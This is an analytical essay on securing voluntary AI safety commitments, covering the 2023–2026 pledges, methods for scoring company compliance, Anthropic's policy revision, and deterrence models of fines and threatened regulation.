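# Direct rules, incentives and compliance culture as ways to secure voluntary safety commitments

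## Voluntary safety commitments and the three ways to secure them

A voluntary safety commitment is a company's public promise to take a safety measure that no law required when it made the promise. Companies in many industries make such promises. Safety policy for artificial intelligence has relied heavily on them since 2023, because governments asked developers for promises before they had laws to apply, and the United States still has no federal statute written for the most capable models.

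One example of a voluntary safety commitment is a promise to have outsiders test a new model before its public release. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), seven companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and to involve independent experts for every major public release. They agreed to test whether a model could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hack, or copy itself, among other things. The promise covered only models more powerful than any then released, and the companies meant it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They did not say who would choose the experts, how long the experts would have with the model, or what would happen if the experts found something alarming.

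### The promises so far

Outside scrutiny has returned in a different form at almost every round of AI commitments.

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the White House commitments. The official fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, is firmer on timing than the longer text: testing comes before release, partly by independent experts.
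- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies joined, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials called the promises a bridge to government action.
- November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment.
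- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They repeated the promise of external red-teaming and added a new one: each would publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. In the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model at all. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had added further signatories by February 2025, when the frameworks fell due.
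- June 2026: President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government review of advanced models before release. Officials finished it by 1 August but would not comment on whether they would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for outside auditors. The companies later agreed to hire theirs by 31 December, as a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* recorded.

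In 2023, outside experts were to test the model. Under the 2026 accord, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it, an auditor instead assesses whether the company's own controls and monitoring work as intended, and could do that well without ever trying to make the model misbehave.

### Made, kept and effective

Anyone judging a commitment has to distinguish three events that press coverage tends to conflate: the company makes the promise, the company keeps it, and the promise has its intended safety benefit.

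The Bletchley agreement shows the gap between making a commitment and keeping it. By late April 2024, three of the four developers had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company has promised anything. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the 2026 signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, words that nobody can show to be false. Other passages are stronger, such as the statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that the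 companies are committed to carrying out the steps.

A company can keep a safety promise without achieving its purpose. It can hire outside testers but give them only two days, give them an early version of the model, or release the model despite their warning. Even good testers with enough time may miss a danger because the evaluation of models was still, according to the White House text, an open area of scientific inquiry. A company may also skip the test and release a model that turns out to be harmless, so a year without accidents is poor evidence that anyone kept a promise.

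Most public evidence is about whether companies did what they promised, and it is indirect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, including external red-teaming, and scored 16 companies on what they had published. The average score was 53%. A "no" for red-teaming may mean that a company did not test, or that it tested and published nothing. Even a "yes" does not show that the promise caused the testing, because the company might have hired the testers anyway. The quantity a government should care about is additional compliance, meaning compliance that would not have happened without the measure in question, and this is much harder to observe.

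### Rules, incentives and culture

Governments, customers and the companies themselves have three broad approaches to getting a promise kept.

A direct rule is a legal duty backed by inspection and penalties. Lawmakers can specify the means a company must use, the outcome it must reach, or the process by which it must manage the risk. Rules that specify the process are called management-based. An incentive attaches a gain or loss to conduct that the company remains free to choose. Examples include subsidies, contracts, legal relief, insurance prices and publicity. A compliance-culture programme is a set of training, internal controls, reporting channels and leadership practices meant to make following the rules a company's normal way of working.

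| Approach | What it would do about the promise of outside testing |
|---|---|
| Direct rule: prescribed means | The law sets the testers' qualifications, the tests they run and the access they get. |
| Direct rule: required outcome | The law sets a level of risk that no released model may exceed. The company decides how to stay below it, with or without outside testers. |
| Direct rule: required management process | The company must write its own testing plan, follow it and keep records that inspectors can read. |
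| Incentive | A government agency buys only models that outsiders have tested, or an insurer charges less to cover them. The company may still decline. |
| Compliance-culture programme | The company builds the outside test into its release schedule, gives a named executive the power to hold a release, and protects staff who report a skipped test. |

Direct rules can require a specific test, an outcome or a process, and each has a drawback. An inspector can easily check whether a company ran a required test, but the test may be out of date within a year. A required outcome does not become outdated in that way, but it works only if someone can measure the risk. A required process makes use of what the company knows about its own models, but this also gives the company room to write an undemanding plan.

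Legislators have so far leaned towards the required process. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that US state bills and the European rules commonly include a written, published safety framework, but that lawmakers disagree about outside testing. Illinois requires it, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used it.

Rules and incentives differ in what happens to a company that refuses to comply. A company that skips a legally required test has broken the law, and paying the fine does not make that acceptable, whereas a company that skips a test that would have won it a contract has only lost the contract. Such incentives may already exist in the market. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, says that large businesses favour suppliers that can show disciplined testing and red-teaming before a model goes into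 use, though this is one analyst's impression and not a measurement of what buyers do.

Compliance culture programmes overlap with direct rules and incentives. A company can start one on its own, but a legislature can also require one, and a customer can make one a condition of purchase. The Seoul signatories promised part of such a programme when they agreed to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to their safety commitments.

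### How the law can bear on a voluntary promise

A government can use the law to secure a voluntary commitment, even though a company that must do something is no longer volunteering. "Voluntary" describes only how the promise came about and does not determine what others may do about it afterwards. A government that wants models tested has more reason to care about the testing than about whether the company does it willingly. It can turn the promise into a legal duty, punish false statements about it, or threaten legal measures if the company breaks it.

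The most direct way to secure a voluntary commitment is to make it a legal duty, and the parties to AI commitments have usually anticipated this. The White House described the 2023 promises as a first step towards binding obligations, and the 2026 signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A commitment to outside testing, for example, would then become an ordinary legal requirement, with the original promise serving as a draft of the law.

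Courts can also help secure voluntary commitments without a new statute. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If most developers hire outside testers, a developer that did not may find it hard to show that it took reasonable care. Courts can apply this standard only after someone has been harmed, and only once the practice has become common.

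Punishing false statements leaves companies free to promise nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the agency's test, which requires a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that matters to the consumer's decision. A company that advertised independent testing when no outsider had seen the model would be an obvious target, but the FTC would find it much harder to act against one that openly withdrew its promise. The last part of the test is also hard to apply to severe risks, because a person choosing a chatbot may not care whether anyone checked if it could help with nerve agents.

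The FTC still brings cases over false claims about what AI products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, but a case over a claim about safety testing would go further than these. An unwelcome side effect is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less or to promise vaguely, because the more exact a promise is, the easier it is to prove a statement about it false.

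The remaining possibility is a background threat that government will impose a stricter rule if voluntary action fails. In 2023 the White House announced the promises together with plans for an executive order and legislation, so the companies had reason to expect stricter rules if the promises failed. A later administration rescinded the order, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the promises. By the autumn of 2026 the federal signals were mixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration had repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, while the FTC was investigating several AI companies and a new task force was considering how existing liability law might apply to them. Making such a threat takes a government very little effort, but it works only while companies believe it.

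### Why companies comply and why they fail

Companies keep burdensome promises for three main reasons. The first is calculation. A company weighs the drawbacks of an outside test (perhaps some weeks of delay, and the risk that a tester leaks something) against the lost contracts, lawsuits or harsher law that could follow from skipping it. The second is a sense of duty, when the people in charge think that the test is right or that people should keep their word. The third is concern for the company's standing with employees, customers, officials and other companies. These motives usually coexist in the same firm, and a safety researcher and a finance director may support the same test for unrelated reasons.

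None of the three secures a commitment permanently. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that by February 2025 it had removed that commitment, citing competition and geopolitics. Employee pressure had helped produce the pledge but was not enough to preserve it. He also describes how competition makes calculation unreliable. All developers might be better off if all were careful, but each gains by moving faster than the rest, so a company that sincerely favours outside testing may drop it when a rival does.

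Failures have three main causes as well, and they call for different responses.

The company may be unwilling to keep its promise. The remedy then has to change what it stands to gain or lose, through a rule with real penalties or an incentive large enough to outweigh the delay. A rule also binds its rival. Training will do little, because staff who know what the promise requires cannot keep it against their leaders' wishes. A culture programme in such a company is likely to produce cosmetic compliance, meaning policies and offices that look like compliance but leave conduct unchanged.

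A company may be unable to keep a commitment to outside testing because it lacks staff to prepare the model or cannot find outsiders with the right expertise. CSIS notes that the European code of practice lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it cannot find adequate experts. Fining such a company would raise its costs without making more testers available. Money, shared testing facilities or a government testing team would help more, as would an internal programme that assigns people and time to the job. A regulator has to check claims of inability, because a company that is merely unwilling could make the same claim.

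A company may also not understand what its promise requires. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 wording was often vague and lacked criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They also found that some promises did not suit some signatories. For example, companies that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). "External red-teaming" could mean a month's work by a specialist laboratory or an afternoon with three academics. The first remedy is clearer wording, which a direct rule can supply even when nobody doubts the company's goodwill. Training then teaches the engineers who schedule the release what the wording means.

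### The order of work

Anyone trying to get a company to keep a voluntary safety commitment should first measure whether the company is keeping it, since nobody can penalise, reward or correct conduct they cannot see. They should then work out what keeping the commitment costs the company, what breaking it would cost, and how likely anyone is to notice a breach. Once they know why the company fails to keep it, they can choose among direct rules, incentives and culture programmes, then combine them and decide in advance when to move from persuasion to penalties.

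The plan then needs adjusting to the AI industry, where a few companies build the leading models and know far more about them than their regulators do. Much of the evidence for each step comes from older fields such as pollution control, workplace safety, nuclear power, aviation and banking, so each step also requires checking whether a result found among thousands of factories would hold for half a dozen AI developers. The accord of September 2026 is a suitable test of the whole sequence because it is recent and its first deadlines are close together.

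## Measuring whether a commitment is kept

A company can keep part of a promise to have outsiders test its new models and break the rest. It might bring in testers for one model but not the next, or let them check whether a model helps with hacking but not whether it helps with biological weapons. Scoring such a promise takes five steps.

1. Split the promise into items that each have a yes-or-no answer.
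2. Write down, before looking at any company, what evidence would earn a yes and what would earn a no.
3. Collect the evidence in the same way for every company, up to a fixed date.
4. Have two people score each item separately, then discuss the items on which they disagree.
5. Compare the result with what the company would probably have done had it promised nothing.

For outside testing, the first two steps might produce this:

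| Item | Enough for a yes | Enough for a no |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders tested the model. | The testers confirm it. | The company admits that nobody outside tested it. |
| They finished before public release. | The testers' report carries an earlier date. | The dates show that testing ended after release. |
| They covered every risk the promise names. | A list of the tests they ran, sorted by risk. | The list leaves out a named risk. |
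| The company did this for every major release. | The same evidence for each release. | One release without outside tests. |

Often the evidence doesn't show whether a commitment was kept. If a company has published nothing about its testers, the accurate entry is "unknown". People who score AI companies often enter a zero instead, which makes the scores harder to interpret, although it simplifies adding them up.

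### The White House promises, scored

Wang and colleagues applied most of this procedure to the 2023 White House commitments, and their study is the best model to copy. They took the wording of their 30 indicators from the eight commitments. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tested its models internally, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the testing covered all the risks named in the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

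The researchers stopped collecting evidence at 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, which is a little generous because about half the final answers were yes, so two people scoring at random would have agreed about half the time. All four researchers discussed the remaining items until they agreed, and they published a justification for every score.

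| Companies | Score |
|---|---|
| All 16 (average) | 53% |
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 (average) | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 (average) | 45% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum (average) | 74% |
| Ten non-members (average) | 41% |

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made sound and images, but 17% on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives this second average as 22.9%, but the company scores reported beside it fit only 17%.) They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is odd because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red-teaming that covered every risk on the White House list.

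Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most capable models, score higher than non-members, and early signatories score higher than later ones. These two leads are not independent evidence that membership and early signing work, because they largely reflect the same companies. The Forum's six members are also six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which is below the average for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the gap is not evidence that the promise changed any company's conduct.

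Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek voluntary commitments. Each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. It should apply only to companies whose business it fits. The public should also be able to verify the result, for example through a report six months after signing in which each company lists what it did for each commitment. Such a report would be especially valuable if it separated new actions from those the company would have taken anyway. The White House had not set up any such mechanism, so the researchers had to search through hundreds of documents.

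### Later scorings

These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024. Newer work has mostly focused on the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul in May 2024.

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is whether a company published a framework. When the deadline passed in February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project announced that most of the sixteen original signatories had fallen short of some part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Four more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve of the twenty as having published a framework.

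A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the text of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will". Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could write much stronger promises by copying one another. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that, as the paper discloses, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

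A low score in that study means that a company promised little, or promised it in words that outsiders cannot use, not that it broke its word. Six other signatories, including Mistral and Inflection, had published no framework, and they did worse than Cohere on the Seoul item.

The broadest recent scoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts read the evidence on each company and gave letter grades in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. They could weigh the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with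 0.33 and had still not published a framework.

The index is more useful for finding evidence than for judging whether a particular company kept a particular promise. Its grades also cover things the companies never promised, such as results on safety benchmarks and limits on military use. Comparisons over time need care because Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered eight companies, and the later edition added a company, two indicators and a new expert. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions. For the first time, it had not returned the institute's questionnaire, but the experts also criticised it over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. The grade does not show how much of the fall came from the missing answers.

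Two careful assessments can also rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the 2026 index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and Meta's was worded more explicitly. The index also counts research, testing and documentation. This makes the index more useful for deciding where to send inspectors, while Stelling and colleagues' scores are better for judging whether Meta has bound itself to anything.

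### Taking disclosure for conduct

All of these scorings rest mainly on what companies publish, and what a company publishes can differ from what it does in either direction.

A company may keep a promise without saying so, and only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that protects its model weights well has a good reason not to describe how, so the 17% average for weight security may partly reflect secrecy. Secrecy probably does not fully explain the score. Wang and colleagues found at least one company that had published enough to pass each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

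The opposite case, in which a company's conduct falls short of its written policy, is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Expert reviewers for the 2026 index thought Meta's written policy on whistleblowers reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. Outsiders could see the conduct in both cases. They could not see a company skip an internal test, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

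Checking whether a company has kept a commitment takes evidence from someone other than the company, such as the testers, former staff or a government inspector. An auditor can also provide it, though an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Until such evidence exists, a scorer can at least keep two columns, one for what the company has published and one for what an outsider has confirmed. Most AI companies would have very few entries in the second column, which is useful for a government to know.

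### Wording that nobody can fail

In the seventh White House commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", among other things. It is hard to imagine conduct that would clearly break this promise. Wang and colleagues had to invent a test, which a company passed if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed. Another reasonable test could have reversed that result, so the score depends as much on the scorers' choice of test as on the companies.

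Where the wording of a commitment gave no guidance, the scorers accepted any constructive step. They gave Meta a yes for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The scorers applied this leniency evenly and explained it, but a reader who sees only the percentage would not know that.

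A company can also pass because a promise never applied to it. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-made sound and images, though many of them make neither. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, against 92% for all sixteen. Other promises leave out the period that matters most. A company that promises to have outsiders test a model before its public release keeps its word even if its own staff have already used the model widely for weeks. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

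The safety frameworks have the same weakness in their highest-stakes commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development. No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that says it will stop when risk becomes "unacceptable" but never defines the word can release any model without breaking its policy.

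A scorer can guard against this by describing, for each item, one realistic event that would count as a failure. If nobody can think of one, the item should be reported as "cannot be scored" and left out of the average. The number of such items is a good measure of how seriously the parties meant the text. Frequent disagreement between two scorers is another warning sign, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement in their own scoring.

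### The selection effect

Even when outsiders confirm that a company kept its promise, the promise may have achieved nothing, because companies that are already careful are more willing to promise care. Crediting a programme with good conduct that its members would have shown anyway is called the selection effect, and the error can be large.

Imagine that an industry association starts a voluntary safety programme. Some companies join and others stay out.

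| | Incidents in the year before | Incidents in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that joined | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| Companies that did not | 40 | 36 | −4 |

The association can truthfully announce that its members have fewer than half as many incidents as other companies, and that their incidents fell by a fifth in one year. Both statements make the programme look excellent. But the joiners had half as many incidents before the programme began, and both groups then improved by four, perhaps because everyone bought the same better equipment. The programme's effect is the joiners' change minus the non-joiners' change:

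(16 − 20) − (36 − 40) = −4 + 4 = 0

A chemical-industry safety programme prevented no incidents. Researchers have compared its members with non-members using a method economists call difference-in-differences.

The method depends on an assumption about what the joiners would have done without the programme. The sum above assumes that they would have prevented as many incidents as the non-joiners did. One could assume instead that both groups would have improved by the same percentage. The non-joiners improved by 10%, so the joiners' incidents would have fallen from 20 to 18 without the programme, and the programme would have prevented the other two. Several years of earlier figures would help show which assumption fits better.

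Hardly any of the table can be filled in for AI commitments. Wang and colleagues scored companies once, well after they had signed, so the "before" column is empty. The "did not join" row is nearly empty too, because most leading American developers signed. Companies also copy one another. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. If that is right, comparing Anthropic with other companies would understate the effect of its promise, because the comparison subtracts any improvement the others copied from Anthropic.

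Without a proper comparison group, the best available substitute is to consider how likely the company was to do each item anyway. All 16 companies passed the White House indicator on reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a list of a model's abilities also advertises it. A yes on that item is therefore almost worthless as evidence of additional compliance. Only Anthropic could show a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, which costs money and impresses few customers, so a yes there is stronger evidence. Internal records can also help. Anthropic says its framework prompted it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it is specific enough for someone with access to dated plans and budgets to check.

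### Scoring a promise that its maker rewrites

Those filters came out of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. It defined a series of levels, each requiring specific safeguards once a model's abilities reached a certain point. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

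On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 and dropped that pledge. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding", and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. It also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

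Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards at the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

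In a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), the company also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats one executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

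Critics reply that a pledge to pause is worth having only if it holds when rivals are ahead. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and warned that if each company's caution depends on the others', all of them can lower their standards together. The timing also counts against Anthropic. The company expected to be unable to provide the safeguards alone at higher levels, which was the situation the pause was meant for, and it wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

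Anthropic's argument about rivals may be right, but it concerns whether the promise was wise, and a scorer needs to record what happened to the promise either way. If scorers use only the current text of a policy, a company can improve its record by deleting whatever it has failed to do. For example, a company that keeps six of ten commitments scores 60%. If it then deletes the other four, its score rises to 100%, although its conduct has not changed.

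To prevent this, scorers should save a dated copy of every version and keep withdrawn items in the count. They also need more labels than "kept" and "broken". A pledge to act under some condition may never have come due, and a withdrawn pledge needs a label of its own. The Anthropic revision would then look like this:

| Item | Until 24 February 2026 | From that date |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Apparently never came due, since the company says that it put the required safeguards in place | Withdrawn |
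| Stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Kept since May 2025, by the company's own account | Score against the new text |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | No such promise | Kept or broken, depending on the publication dates |

"Withdrawn" is a fairer label than "broken" here, because Anthropic announced and explained the change, and says it always meant the policy to change as models improved. A company that quietly edits a web page deserves a lower score. Stelling and colleagues describe a less open case at xAI, whose draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them.

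The record also needs regular updating. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy between April and May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the edits. In July 2026 it also changed its list of public goals. It declared that one of its own documents fulfilled its goal of a roadmap for policymakers, and it replaced a 90-day deadline in another goal with different wording. These changes may be reasonable, and the company deserves credit for logging them, but it decided for itself that it had met the roadmap goal. An outside scorer should check the document against the goal as originally worded. Old scores should also state which version of the policy they apply to, since the 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic was for version 2.2, which is no longer in force.

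A company cannot withdraw every promise by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly reported. They made that promise to governments, and it has no exception for what competitors do. A scorer should therefore count a pledge to stop among each company's commitments, even if the company's own framework no longer includes one.

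## Calculating whether a company will keep a costly commitment

A promise to have outsiders test new models costs a company almost nothing on the day it signs. The cost comes later, when a model is ready to sell and the testers want another month. A company that decides purely by calculation will keep the promise at that point if

C < p × L + B

- C is the extra cost of keeping the promise, such as the testers' fees, staff time and sales lost during the delay.
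- p is the chance that someone catches the company breaking the promise and makes it pay.
- L is the total loss that then follows: fines, damages owed to people the model harmed, and customers who leave.
- B is any direct benefit of keeping the promise, such as learning about a flaw while it is still cheap to fix.

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave this reasoning its standard form. In Becker's account, a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected value of the offence is

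EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender places on each outcome. If a company values every dollar equally, which economists call being risk-neutral, the expression shrinks to Y − pf, and the offence pays whenever Y is larger than pf. For a broken promise, Y is what the company saves by breaking it (C − B) and f is L, which gives the test above.

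Becker was writing about breaches of the law. When no law requires a safety test, the fine may be zero, and L then consists of the losses that customers, courts and business partners impose. L includes the harm that an unsafe model does to other people only if someone makes the company pay for it. Even then, the company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster costing ten times the company's value adds no more to L than one that would just bankrupt it.

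Treating p as a single number is a simplification, because p can differ between penalties. Customers may leave as soon as a newspaper reports a skipped test, but a company is fined only if a regulator is also willing to act. If outsiders discover half of all breaches and the regulator fines half of those, p is 50% for the loss of customers and 25% for the fine.

### A four-week delay

Suppose a company earns $65 billion a year, or about $5 billion every four weeks. An outside test would delay its new model by four weeks and reduce its revenue over that time by 2%. Keeping the promise would therefore cost about $100 million, not counting the testers' fees. If the company skips the test, it has a 50% chance of paying a fine.

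| Fine | Expected cost at a 50% chance | Chance at which the fine equals the cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.5 million | None. Even a certain fine is too small. |
| 3% of annual turnover ($1.95 billion) | $975 million | About 5% |

The last column is the cost of the delay divided by the fine. For the larger fine, this is $100 million ÷ $1.95 billion, or about 5%. If the company thinks its chance of paying that fine is higher than this, keeping the promise is cheaper. No amount of inspection would make the smaller fine sufficient by itself.

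Lost business could still make up the difference. At a 50% chance, L has to reach $200 million before skipping the test stops being profitable. The company would lose that much if the scandal cost it about 0.3% of a year's revenue on top of the $1 million fine. A regulator with a low maximum fine may therefore achieve more by publishing its findings than by collecting the fine.

The $100 million is a rough figure. Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the company avoids the expense of serving those customers and some buyers wait for the new model. If the testers find a flaw that would have cost $30 million to repair after release, the net cost falls to $70 million and the break-even chance to 3.6%.

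For a risk-neutral company, a certain fine of $100 million and a 5% chance of a $2 billion fine are equally bad. Becker concluded that a government facing risk-neutral offenders would do best to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous amounts, because inspectors and courts cost money while a larger fine only transfers it. This is poor advice for AI commitments. The company may be unable to pay, and with only half a dozen leading developers, a regulator that rarely catches anyone might go years without imposing a penalty that the others could learn from.

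In Becker's model, a 10% larger fine deters more than a 10% higher chance of conviction if the offender dislikes risk. The certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, as people with judicial experience commonly believe, only if the offender likes risk. It isn't obvious which is true of an AI developer. A profitable company with a great deal to lose may be cautious, while one that expects to fail unless it releases first may be willing to gamble.

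### The threat of a law

The same calculation applies to the threat of a stricter law. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled agreements with regulators that polluters join because of such a threat. They returned to these agreements in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998).

Suppose a law would cost a company $400 million and has a 30% chance of passing. The law's expected cost is $120 million, so the company gains from any voluntary action that averts the law and costs less than that. If the chance of the law passing falls to 10%, the action must cost less than $40 million. The four-week delay in the earlier example, which costs $100 million, would be worth accepting at 30% but not at 10%, and the company would stop accepting it once the chance fell below 25%.

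These limits assume that voluntary action removes the threat completely. If it only reduces the chance of the law from 30% to 20%, it is worth $40 million to the company:

(30% − 20%) × $400 million = $40 million

Both sides can gain from such a bargain. Segerson and Miceli point out that voluntary agreements may lower compliance costs by giving companies more flexibility, and may also save administrative costs. If outside testing gives the public as much protection for $100 million as the law would for $400 million, the government has little reason to insist on the law. But although the company would pay up to $120 million, it will offer the least that stops the law, which is likely to be a vague promise if the government would settle for one.

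A further difficulty is that a promise may stop a bill before the company has to pay for the testing it promised. If legislators cannot credibly bring the bill back, the threat that led the company to sign gives it no reason to keep its word. Anyone relying on the threat needs to estimate the chance of a new law when the testing is due, which in the United States may be very different from the chance when the company signed.

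Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, presents a model in which voluntary programmes may be weak tools that a government turns to when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. Companies then have no law to avert, so the threat of one does little to deter them from breaking a promise. The signed agreement could look the same whether or not a law was likely, so an observer has to look at the legislature to tell which was the case.

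### Free riders and faster rivals

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so a company benefits when others prevent it. For example, six developers might face a 30% chance of a law that would cost each of them $400 million. Each could spend $100 million on outside testing, and legislators would drop the law if at least four did.

| Number of other companies that test | What the company gains by testing | Its best choice |
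|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | Nothing, because the law stays a threat | Skip the test |
| Three | $120 million, because its own test averts the law | Test |
| Four or five | Nothing, because the law is dead anyway | Skip the test |

This leaves two stable results, in which either four companies test and two free ride, or nobody tests. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found a result like the first in a model of an industry that has to meet a joint pollution target or pay an emissions tax. Some firms still had a reason to take part even though others were free riding. A voluntary scheme can therefore work despite free riding, but a government that wants all six companies to test needs more than a threat against the whole industry.

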